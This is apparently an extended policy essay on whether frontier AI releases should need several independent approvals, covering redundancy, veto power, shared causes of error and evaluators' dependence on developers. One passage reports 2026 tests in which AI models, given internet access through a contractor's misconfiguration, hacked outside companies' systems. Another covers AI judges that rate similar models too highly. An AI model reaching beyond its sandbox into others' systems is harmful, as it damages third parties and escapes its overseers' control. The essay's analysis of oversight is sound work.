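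An agreement is also harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose four people know that an evaluator agreed to ignore a bad test result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. With 40 people it is about 87 per cent. Legal protection for those who speak raises these chances, while a common employer or confidentiality agreement may make all of them less likely to speak. However, if approvers soften their judgement without being asked, there is no agreement to reveal.

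### Whether a weak approval does harm

A critic can reply that a weak approval is worse than none because it makes everyone else less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), about the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 2001 attacks. Besides the risk that one fault defeats every guard, he described "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the work, and "overcompensation", in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels protected. A regulator might test less thoroughly after reading an evaluator's approval, and a developer might attempt a riskier model because four bodies will check it.

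Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tried milder assumptions to show how much the results depend on this one. The table applies three of these assumptions to approvers, any one of whom can stop a dangerous release. It gives the chance that at least one notices the danger, assuming they miss dangers independently.

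| Number of approvers | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone | Each addition cuts everyone by 15% | Each addition cuts everyone by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, four approvers are barely better than one. Bunn thought a collapse to zero implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces, but he knew of no public data on the size of the effect. He read Sagan's article as a warning rather than proof that more guards are worse. He also noted that people can be braver in larger groups. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might fight. A small evaluator might similarly find it easier to refuse a model if a regulator could refuse it too.

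In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three problems. Shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of shared faults. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to shared faults but did not make it backfire. Because the simulation builds in Sagan's hypotheses, it can show their consequences but not whether real people behave that way.

Experiments on people give some reassurance. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked participants to find rare targets in simulated mammograms, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. Second inspectors who could see the first inspectors' marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors did. These pairs still found more targets than people working alone, with the pairs finding about 67 per cent in the final block of trials.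 Pairs who could not see each other's marks did about as well. Other studies that Cymek reviews are less encouraging. In one, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant together checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

These participants had no financial reason to miss a target. The experiments therefore address reduced vigilance but not dependence, and a dependent approver may contribute much less than a second inspector. Suppose a regulator alone catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and an evaluator would catch 20 per cent of those the regulator misses. Together they catch 84 per cent. But if the evaluator's approval makes the regulator slightly less thorough and it catches only 75 per cent, the total falls back to 80 per cent (1 − 0.25 × 0.8). If the evaluator could catch half of what the regulator missed, the regulator's own rate would have to fall to 60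 per cent to cancel the benefit. The critic's objection is therefore strongest against the weakest approvers.

A weak approver could also get worse without anyone noticing. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that when a backup prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the main safeguard failed. An approval rule could reduce this risk by requiring each body to decide before seeing the others' conclusions, list what it did not test, and report dangers that an earlier reviewer missed.

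### Refusals that would support the lenient view

On the strict view, dependence removes the power to refuse, so dependent bodies should refuse only when the developer loses little by it. On the lenient view, some will also block plans the developer badly wants. The most useful evidence would be documented refusals by dependent bodies that changed a decision, with proof of what the developer intended beforehand and how long the change lasted.

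Axon provides a partial example. In 2019 its ethics board advised that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon announced that it would not use the technology. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reports that the chief executive cited technological limitations as well as serious ethical concerns, so Axon may have given up little by following the advice. In December 2025 the company began testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada, against a list of 6,341 people. According to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, the chief executive called this early field research, not a product launch. A former chair of the board objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting.

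Supporters of the lenient view can point out that a board with no veto influenced Axon for six years. Those who favour the strict view can answer that the influence did not last, and that Axon ignored the board's vote on drones until board members went public. The members also said that Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data after they objected, but had rejected their advice on other occasions. Nobody can calculate how often the board succeeded without a full list of its recommendations and Axon's responses. A study of AI approvers would have the same problem. Public resignations are much easier to find than quiet approvals, so a researcher would also have to look for cases in which a dependent body saw good reasons to refuse and approved anyway.

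## The case against adding required approvals

Supporters of the strict and lenient views disagree about which bodies will refuse a developer, but both count a refusal as a sign that the rule works. A third group focuses on the harm that refusals can do. Drawing on political theory and the economics of property, they argue that another required approval may obscure who decides, give someone a new power to abuse, leave useful models idle, or let a competitor that needs nobody's consent take the lead.

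### Bodin and Hobbes on shared power

The French jurist Jean Bodin, who lived through the wars between Catholics and Huguenots, believed that only a prince with absolute and indivisible power could restore peace, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*. In *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, part of a larger work of 1576, he denied that Polybius's mixed constitution could exist. He saw sovereignty as above all the power to make laws that bind everyone else, and argued that if the prince, nobles and people all shared it, nobody would be left to obey.

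Bodin therefore looked for whoever could create and dissolve a state's offices. Rome's consuls could not make laws, declare war or spend public money, and the senate's decisions had no force unless the people confirmed them or the tribunes agreed. The people had set up these offices and could take their powers back, so Bodin classed Rome as a popular state. In Venice the Great Council made the laws and appointed and dismissed officials, so the doge and the senate held their authority only in trust.

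Under Bodin's test, a single minister who can replace the head of the regulator, end the evaluator's role and exempt the cloud host decides which models are released, however many signatures the rule requires. Bodin agrees with the strict view on this. But its supporters would respond by making the approvers more independent, and Bodin thought that really dividing power was dangerous. If nobles made the laws while everyone owed personal allegiance to a supreme magistrate, the nobles could forbid anyone to swear that allegiance, the magistrate could forbid anyone to obey the nobles, and only arms could settle the dispute. He claimed that Denmark had never enjoyed a secure peace since its king had to share power with the nobility.

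In *De Cive*, Thomas Hobbes imagined a government in which a king appoints officials and decides on war, lords judge, the people grant money, and all three make laws together. He objected that each citizen is still as much a subject as anyone can be while the three agree, and that their disagreement brings back civil war, which is worse than any subjection. In *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he called such a government "three independent factions". He wrote that it might fail to pass good laws for lack of consent or, more often, fail to raise the money it needed to survive. Hobbes also argued that a judge with power over the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need another judge in turn, and so on without end.

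The first half of the dilemma is partly right. If all four approvers want a release, the rule protects nobody else. But Hobbes overlooked that the need to agree limits what they can do, since each will reject changes it considers worse than the status quo. The second half applies poorly to AI, because a disagreement over a model normally leaves it unreleased, and courts can enforce that outcome without a war. Hobbes's remark about money is more relevant. If attackers were already exploiting a fault in hospital software and only a new model could repair it quickly, waiting for one missing approval could do serious harm.

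### What a body can do with a veto

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the most direct warning against required approvals for AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a proposal under which AI chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed for it. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the signing rights. They call the idea speculative and think it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. They say it could spread power by stopping a lone company from taking a step that affects everyone, but could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a right to refuse.

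An approver can use the threat of a veto to make a developer do what the approver wants. Suppose a developer needs a regulator's consent for a release worth billions of dollars. In return, the regulator might ask it to drop a lawsuit or make the model more favourable to the government. Adding the evaluator and the host as approvers would not restrain the regulator, because neither can give consent in its place. Madison's branches of government can block one another, but every veto in the four-approver case applies to the developer, so a drafter who wants the approvers to check one another has to provide for that separately.

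Sastry and colleagues add that well-meant efforts to give many interested parties a veto have blocked desirable progress, even towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. In AI this could happen if an approver held up a model with better safeguards and customers went on using an older, less safe one.

Each new approver also increases the risk of leaks. Approvers need detailed information about a training run to judge it, and some of that information is commercially sensitive. If it leaks, rivals may benefit and dangerous capabilities may spread faster. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into "zero-knowledge" proofs, a cryptographic method of confirming a claim without revealing the information behind it. Until such proofs work for training runs, approvers will need to see the sensitive details themselves.

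### Empty shops and a car park

In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the legal scholar Michael Heller asked why many Moscow shops stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. He argued that too many parties had a right to keep others out of each shop, so nobody could use it. He called this an anticommons, in contrast to a commons such as an open fishery, which people overuse because many may use it and nobody may exclude them.

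Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modelled the idea mathematically. They imagined a car park beside a village, with plenty of free parking a mile away. Its spaces become less valuable as it fills up. A driver needs a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another, and each seller sets its price without consulting the other.

Suppose a nearby parking space is worth $12 more than a distant one when the car park is almost empty, and each car reduces that difference by 10 cents, so it reaches zero at 120 cars. A single owner earns the most by charging $6, which attracts 60 cars and brings in $360. If drivers must pay two separate sellers, each seller charges $4. Drivers then pay $8 in total, only 40 cars park, and the sellers earn $320 between them.

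Neither seller can do better alone. If the red permit costs $4, the green seller earns $160 by also charging $4, but only $150 by charging either $3 or $5. Cutting the green price to $3 would bring in ten more cars and earn the red seller another $40, but the green seller has no reason to count that gain. As the number of sellers rises, the loss grows:

| Permit sellers | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars parked | Joint earnings |
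|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 | 60 | $360 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $8.00 | 40 | $320 |
| 4 | $2.40 | $9.60 | 24 | $230 |
| 9 | $1.20 | $10.80 | 12 | $130 |

In general, n sellers reduce the number of cars to 1/(n + 1) of the number that would park for nothing.

The model does not support critics who want no approver at all. If parking is free, 120 cars crowd in and the site's whole advantage disappears. The car park does best with one seller, so by analogy one approver would be better than none or four. The model also implies the opposite of the strict view's advice about independence. If the two sellers colluded, they would charge $6 in total, and 60 cars could park instead of 40. Approvers who coordinated might likewise make fewer demands on a developer, though they might also agree to overlook the same faults.

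That last possibility has no counterpart in the model, which includes no dangerous cars for the sellers to keep out. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials may not be trying to make money and may have authority to refuse permits "only with cause". They claim only a partial insight into regulation, although Yoon (2000), in *Majoritarian Management of the Commons and Anti-Commons*, thought the model applied directly to many cases in which developers need permits from several agencies. Buchanan and Yoon's evidence about regulators is thin. One example, which Buchanan heard about on a visit, is a would-be resort builder in Sardinia who needed permits from tourism, hotel and wildlife agencies. They also accept that environmental authorities have stopped some harmful projects along with valuable ones.

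An approver's demands can do more damage when they come after the developer has paid for training. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the finished model would earn $3 billion. Once the model is trained, four approvers each demand concessions worth $600 million, such as a discount, a longer computing contract or early access for favoured customers. One demand would still leave the developer with a profit, but the four together cost $2.4 billion. The developer will pay, because it has already spent the $1 billion and releasing the model still brings in $600 million more than shelving it. But it loses $400 million overall, and it would not have trained the model if it had foreseen this.

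Economists call this problem hold-up. Approvers could prevent it by committing to their conditions for release before training starts. Nobody would know yet what the model could do, so approvers would need a way to add conditions if training revealed a new danger.

### Rivals who need no approval

An approval rule binds only the companies it covers. If a developer is three months ahead of a competitor that needs no approval, and its own approvals take four months, the competitor will release first and may take its customers. The rule will have moved power to another company, possibly a less careful one, instead of limiting it. If the developer is a year ahead, the same delay harms it much less. The argument is therefore strongest when competitors are close and approvals are slow.

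Most evidence on how companies escape such rules comes from American limits on exporting AI chips to China, which Sastry and colleagues discuss. In the short term, people tried to smuggle chips, use chips that the rules did not cover or rent computing power from cloud hosts. In the longer term, the limits also give China more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would reduce American influence. Sastry and colleagues expect that some controls will also drive work to countries with lighter rules, and that customers may prefer the hosts least able to monitor them. However, export controls deny chips outright, so a developer that usually gets its approvals has less reason to leave than a company subject to those controls.

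Governments may also be able to apply approval requirements to most serious competitors. Frontier training needs large data centres and chips from a very concentrated industry, so only a few companies can do it as long as more computing power keeps producing better models. Covering most competitors becomes harder over time, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. A country can also require approval for any model sold within its borders, wherever the developer is based. Foreign competitors would then have to wait too, but the requirement would not apply to a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use.

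Hall suggests that a company make its commitment conditional on its rivals facing equivalent limits. This would remove the competitive disadvantage, but every company could wait for the others to go first.

### What critics would do instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The law might apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. They contrast this with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Critics objected that more models would cross that threshold as computing became cheaper. AI systems' abilities also depend increasingly on the software around a model, the other models it works with and the computing power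 used to run it.

Under their scheme, regulators could look at a company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. A review of one release could easily miss both. Regulators could also supervise the company's use of a model that only its own staff use.

The proposal still allows vetoes. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what a covered company must do, and their scheme is compatible with strict or light requirements. A law could apply only to large developers and still require four approvals for every release. If it required none, the supervisor might find out about a dangerous model only after the public had it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A supervisor could get to know so few companies well, but its staff might also see those companies as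 their most likely future employers.

Another alternative is liability, which leaves the release decision to the developer and makes it pay for any harm. Sastry and colleagues note that policymakers have often preferred to impose costs after the event. They make an exception for harms too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company with assets of $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. Liability therefore gives it at most a tenth of the incentive to be careful that it would have if it could pay in full.

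A government could also license several private overseers and let each developer choose one. No overseer could then hold up a developer, because the developer could switch to another. But the developer could also pick the most lenient one, and established overseers would have reason to lobby against any public regulator that might replace them.

One public regulator would avoid this competition in leniency. Voters and courts would also know whom to blame for a bad decision, whereas four approvers could blame one another. The drawback is that anyone who captured the regulator would control every release, a danger that requiring several approvals is meant to reduce.

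### Limiting the power to refuse

Supporters of several approvals can accept much of this criticism and restrict what each approver may do. A law could list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a failed security test, so that a host could not refuse to win a longer contract. Sastry and colleagues recommend similar legal limits on the controls that regulators may impose and the information they may request. But the list would also stop an approver from refusing because of a danger that nobody had foreseen.

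Deadlines stop an approver from gaining by delay, but if silence counts as consent, as it did under the 1938 American drug statute, an understaffed approver will let unsafe models through. If silence counts as refusal, the deadline does little more than set the date when the developer can appeal. Written reasons make a pretext easier to expose, though they may also reveal details of the model that should stay secret.

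Sastry and colleagues also recommend opportunities for judicial review. A court could overturn an abusive refusal, but it would then have final authority, much as Hobbes said of a judge set over the sovereign. Both refusals and approvals should be open to appeal. If a developer can challenge refusals but nobody can challenge approvals, appeals can only increase the number of releases.

These limits matter most for the approvers that the strict view favours. When every approver must agree, bodies whose objections are unrelated block more releases than bodies that always object together. Independence therefore makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous model, but also that someone will stop a harmless one. Rules on appointment and pay cannot produce one effect without the other.

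A rule that doesn't require unanimity deals with hold-up more directly, because a developer that needs only two of three approvals can proceed without a body that makes an unreasonable demand. But the two approvals may come from allies. The table compares three rules, assuming that the three bodies are the evaluator, the host and the regulator, and that the evaluator and the host have the same main investor and act together.

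| Approvals required | Which body can block alone? | Can the evaluator and host approve alone? | Can the evaluator and host block together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Any of them | No | Yes |
| Any two | None | Yes | Yes |
| The regulator and one other | Only the regulator | No | Yes |

If the three bodies count equally, no number of required approvals can both keep any single body from having a veto and stop two allies from approving alone. The first aim allows at most two required approvals, and the second needs three. Requiring three approvals from four bodies would achieve both aims, but the fourth body is the developer's own board. If the board always votes as the managers wish, the developer needs only two of the other three approvals, so the evaluator and the host can again approve the model over the regulator's refusal.

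## How shared causes of error weaken a set of approvals

Honest approvers can all approve the same dangerous model without colluding. They may read the same test report, hire the same contractor or miss a danger that anyone would find hard to see. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Even if only a small share of the approvers' errors have a common cause, their combined protection can fall sharply.

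### Adding shared errors to the calculation

In the earlier example, the evaluator, the cloud host and the regulator each wrongly approve a dangerous model with probability p = 0.1. If all three must approve and their errors are independent, 10 of every 10,000 dangerous models get through.

The beta-factor model, which engineers use for backup pumps, sensors and other duplicated equipment, divides each error rate into two parts. A fraction β of the errors comes from a cause that affects every approver at once, and the rest arises separately in each. If β = 0.2, the shared cause makes everyone err with probability βp = 0.02. Each approver also errs separately with probability (1 − β)p = 0.08, and the three separate errors coincide with probability 0.08³, or about 0.0005. The chance that all three approve a dangerous model is therefore about

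βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205

This is about 20 times the figure for unrelated errors, although four fifths of each approver's errors still don't come from the shared cause. The table gives the number of dangerous models, out of 10,000, that every approver would approve.

| Number of approvers | No shared errors | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
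| 2 | 100 | 140 | 264 | 525 |
| 3 | 10 | 59 | 205 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 51 | 200 | 500 |

When β is 0.2, adding approvers cannot bring the number of dangerous releases below 200, because the shared cause would mislead them too. A fourth approver prevents only five more dangerous releases, whereas halving β to 0.1 would reduce the total for three approvers from 205 to about 107. A drafter who can make only one improvement would therefore do better to require a second, separate set of tests than to give another body a veto based on the first set.

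On the same numbers, a later approval deserves less weight than an earlier one. If the first approver has missed a danger, the second misses it about 26 per cent of the time. If both have missed it, the third misses it about 78 per cent of the time, because by then most of the dangerous models still undetected are ones that the shared cause hides from every approver.

One approver outside the shared cause makes a large difference. If the evaluator and regulator have β = 0.2 between them but the host's errors are unrelated to theirs, only about 26 in 10,000 dangerous models get past all three, compared with 205 when all three share the cause. A less accurate approver can therefore be the better choice. If a regulator misses 10 per cent of dangerous models, adding a second approver with the same error rate and β = 0.2 lets 264 in 10,000 through, while adding one that misses 20 per cent for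 unrelated reasons lets 200 through.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause misleads either everyone or no one. A faulty report might mislead the evaluator and the board while the host relies on its own security checks. The value of 0.2 for β is also a guess, meant only as an illustration. Engineers can estimate β for industrial equipment from failure records or with checklists in safety standards, but bodies with a veto over frontier models have no comparable record.

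### The cost in safe models

Requiring unanimity also blocks about 27 per cent of safe releases if each of the three approvers wrongly refuses one safe model in ten, independently of the others. Shared errors reduce this share, but only to about 24 per cent if a fifth of the wrongful refusals have a common cause.

Going from unrelated errors to β = 0.2 lets through about 20 times as many dangerous models but blocks only about an eighth fewer safe ones. This difference changes the comparison between unanimity and a rule that requires any two of the three approvals. The figures below are per 10,000 models of each kind.

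| Errors and approval rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, all three must approve | 10 | 2,710 |
| Unrelated errors, any two must approve | 280 | 280 |
| β = 0.2, all three must approve | 205 | 2,370 |
| β = 0.2, any two must approve | 380 | 380 |

With β = 0.2, unanimity blocks about six times as many safe models as the two-of-three rule and lets through a little more than half as many dangerous ones. If errors were unrelated, it would let through only one twenty-eighth as many dangerous models. A drafter who assumes unrelated errors will therefore overestimate how much unanimity reduces dangerous approvals. Unanimity may still be the right rule if a dangerous release would be catastrophic.

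### When five judgements count as 1.67

Some panels average their members' scores instead of giving each member a veto. Five assessors might each estimate the chance that a model could help someone build a weapon, with the decision resting on the mean. Statisticians can then calculate an effective number of judgements:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of assessors and ρ is the correlation between any two assessors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if the exercise were repeated. The average of n unrelated estimates of equal quality has 1/n the variance of a single estimate. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the average is only as precise as an average of fewer unrelated estimates.

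Five assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67, independent assessors. A hundred count as 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can reach 2, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, five assessors count as 3.57.

This formula applies to the precision of averages and gives wrong answers for a unanimity rule. Suppose a shared cause makes all five approvers err in 5.3 per cent of cases, and each approver errs independently in 5 per cent of the remaining cases. Each then errs about 10 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between any two approvers' errors is 0.5. All five miss the danger in about 5.3 per cent of cases, but treating them as 1.67 independent approvers gives 0.1 to the power 1.67, or only about 2 per cent. The correlation between pairs is therefore not enough to determine how often a whole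 set of approvers fails together.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone proposed requiring several approvals for AI. In N-version programming, separate people write versions of a program from one specification, and a computer compares the outputs. Railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden used two such programs and turned red if the results differed. This works like a unanimity rule, and it protects passengers when one program is wrong but not when both make the same mistake.

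Advocates of multi-version programming generally assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some argued that each version could therefore be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common test would not filter out common faults.

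The 27 finished programs then ran on a million further cases, and the researchers compared the results with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when less than one would be expected. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

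Working at separate universities did not prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the participants gave strikingly similar answers.

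Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. For AI approvers, this would mean that errors can coincide even if the approvers have no funder, supplier or report in common. Suppose nine in ten dangerous models have a fairly visible fault, which each approver misses 5 per cent of the time, and the tenth has a well-hidden fault, which each misses 55 per cent of the time. Each approver still misses 10 per cent of dangers overall, but three approvers would all miss about 1.7 per cent, or 17 times as many as if every danger were equally hard to find. A fourth approver would reduce this to 0.9 per cent, so adding approvers keeps helping in this example, unlike in the beta-factor model. Using different methods could help more, because an approver that examines training records might find a fault that three others miss when all of them only test the finished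 model's behaviour.

The experiment covered only one task, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that multiple versions are useless, only that theory may overstate their reliability, and they suggested that a larger number of versions might still reach a required standard. Proponents of N-version programming strongly criticised the work. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which the two researchers published in response, accuses some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Whether or not the exact numbers carry over, the experiment makes it hard to defend independence as a starting assumption.

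Independence is also hard to establish by testing. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. Approvers have the same difficulty at much less demanding levels of reliability. To rule out a 2 per cent rate of joint error with 95 per cent confidence, three approvers would have to review about 150 models known to be dangerous without all three missing the danger in any one model. To support a claim of one joint error in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 such models. Developers have produced far fewer frontier models than that, so the claim would have to rest on how the approvers work and on tests with deliberately planted faults.

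### Mistakes that AI models share

Approvers increasingly use AI models to read records and mark test answers, which creates another way for their errors to coincide. The risk is obvious when two approvers use the same model, but measurements of models' errors suggest that using models from different companies doesn't make the approvers' opinions independent either.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. One leaderboard, Helm, had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Two models guessing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time, but these models agreed about 60 per cent of the time. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, had results for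 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Those models agreed about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same developer agreed more often than others, but only by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. Choosing a rival company's model therefore removes only part of the shared error, and choosing the most accurate model available may bring some of it back.

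These percentages cannot serve as values of β because they do not measure how often two approvers are both wrong about the same model. A decision to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer, so two approvers who are both wrong about a model necessarily agree. The percentages do suggest that models often go wrong in similar ways.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to what a drafter needs. In its simplest form it is

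(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach given their accuracy. Two reviewers who are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, because both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When the two are equally accurate, as here, this is the same quantity as the correlation ρ in the formula for averages. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

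Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

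Kim and colleagues explain that a judge model accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also rejects some right answers that it would have got wrong, so it underrates more accurate models. The second error is a particular concern for frontier models, which are often more capable than the models available to outside evaluators. In a test of whether a new model knows how to do something dangerous, an older judge could mark correct answers as wrong and make the new model look safer than it is.

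In a simulation in the same paper, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed their top quarter. If the rankings had been random, an applicant would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance of rejection by all 20 firms (0.75²⁰). In fact, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of them were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of this agreement was error, but applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

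Both papers are limited as evidence about approvals because they rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, and neither asked models to judge whether a frontier model was safe to release. Goel and colleagues note that the correlation they found between similarity and high marks does not show that one causes the other. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones. If the trend with accuracy has continued, newer models' errors will be more alike, but the older data cannot confirm that.

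Outside reviewers already depend on AI for work of this kind. After a security incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 that involved OpenAI's models, three researchers from two non-profits spent six days on site examining OpenAI's records. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the researchers said they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" because there was so much material, and they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

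The researchers knew about these weaknesses and published them, so readers could allow for them. An approver with a deadline might be less careful or less open. A second review by another body would not correct the agents' omissions if it used similar agents on the same records. People could find out how much the agents miss by reading a random sample of the records without AI help. The sample would be most informative if it included material the agents had judged unimportant.

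### One contractor behind four developers' tests

The clearest recent example of a shared supplier in frontier AI is Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity abilities. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had affected outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular. On 5 August, Pardesi and Dey (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had given one of Meta's models internet access. Irregular told them that this was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

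Two days later Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September Google confirmed that it had also had incidents. Irregular then acknowledged that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue, and that it had told the developers about it in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The Hugging Face incident had a different cause.

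The public therefore learned about one fault through a series of separate announcements over about seven weeks. Constantin observes that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers. Counting the four disclosures as independent warnings would have overstated how much they revealed about the developers, just as counting four approvals that rest on one test as independent overstates how much they reveal about a model.

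The incidents show that competing companies can depend on the same small contractor, and that outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong. They are not an example of approvers failing together, because the four developers were not voting on one model and the reports include no claim that the fault changed a test result or a release decision. But if an evaluator, a regulator and a cloud host all used such a contractor, a fault in its test environment could affect all three reviews. A rule requiring each approver to name its contractors would at least allow someone to map these dependencies before a decision.

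Sharing a contractor also has advantages, since a specialist may do better work than three separate bodies could, and when it corrects a fault, all its clients benefit at once. Suppose that hiring the best contractor halves each approver's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but that a fifth of the remaining errors come from the contractor and are shared by all three approvers. All three then approve about 1 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 0.1 per cent for three less accurate approvers whose errors are unrelated. Each body has a good reason to hire the contractor, even though the set of approvals becomes about ten times more likely to fail.

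## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator that shares no contractor, funder or method with the other approvers may still give the developer the answer it wants. The developer may pay the evaluator's fees, choose what it sees, vet its staff or decide whether to invite it back. Most warnings about this dependence concern money, but some of the best-known evaluators of frontier models take no fees from the developers they assess. They do rely on those developers for access, and this reliance can restrict what they find and what they may publish.

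### Whether payment changes verdicts

A favourable audit may mean that the company behaved well or that the auditor wanted to keep a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) distinguished between these explanations with a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

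Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon afterwards, independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particle emissions, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much readings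 varied between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

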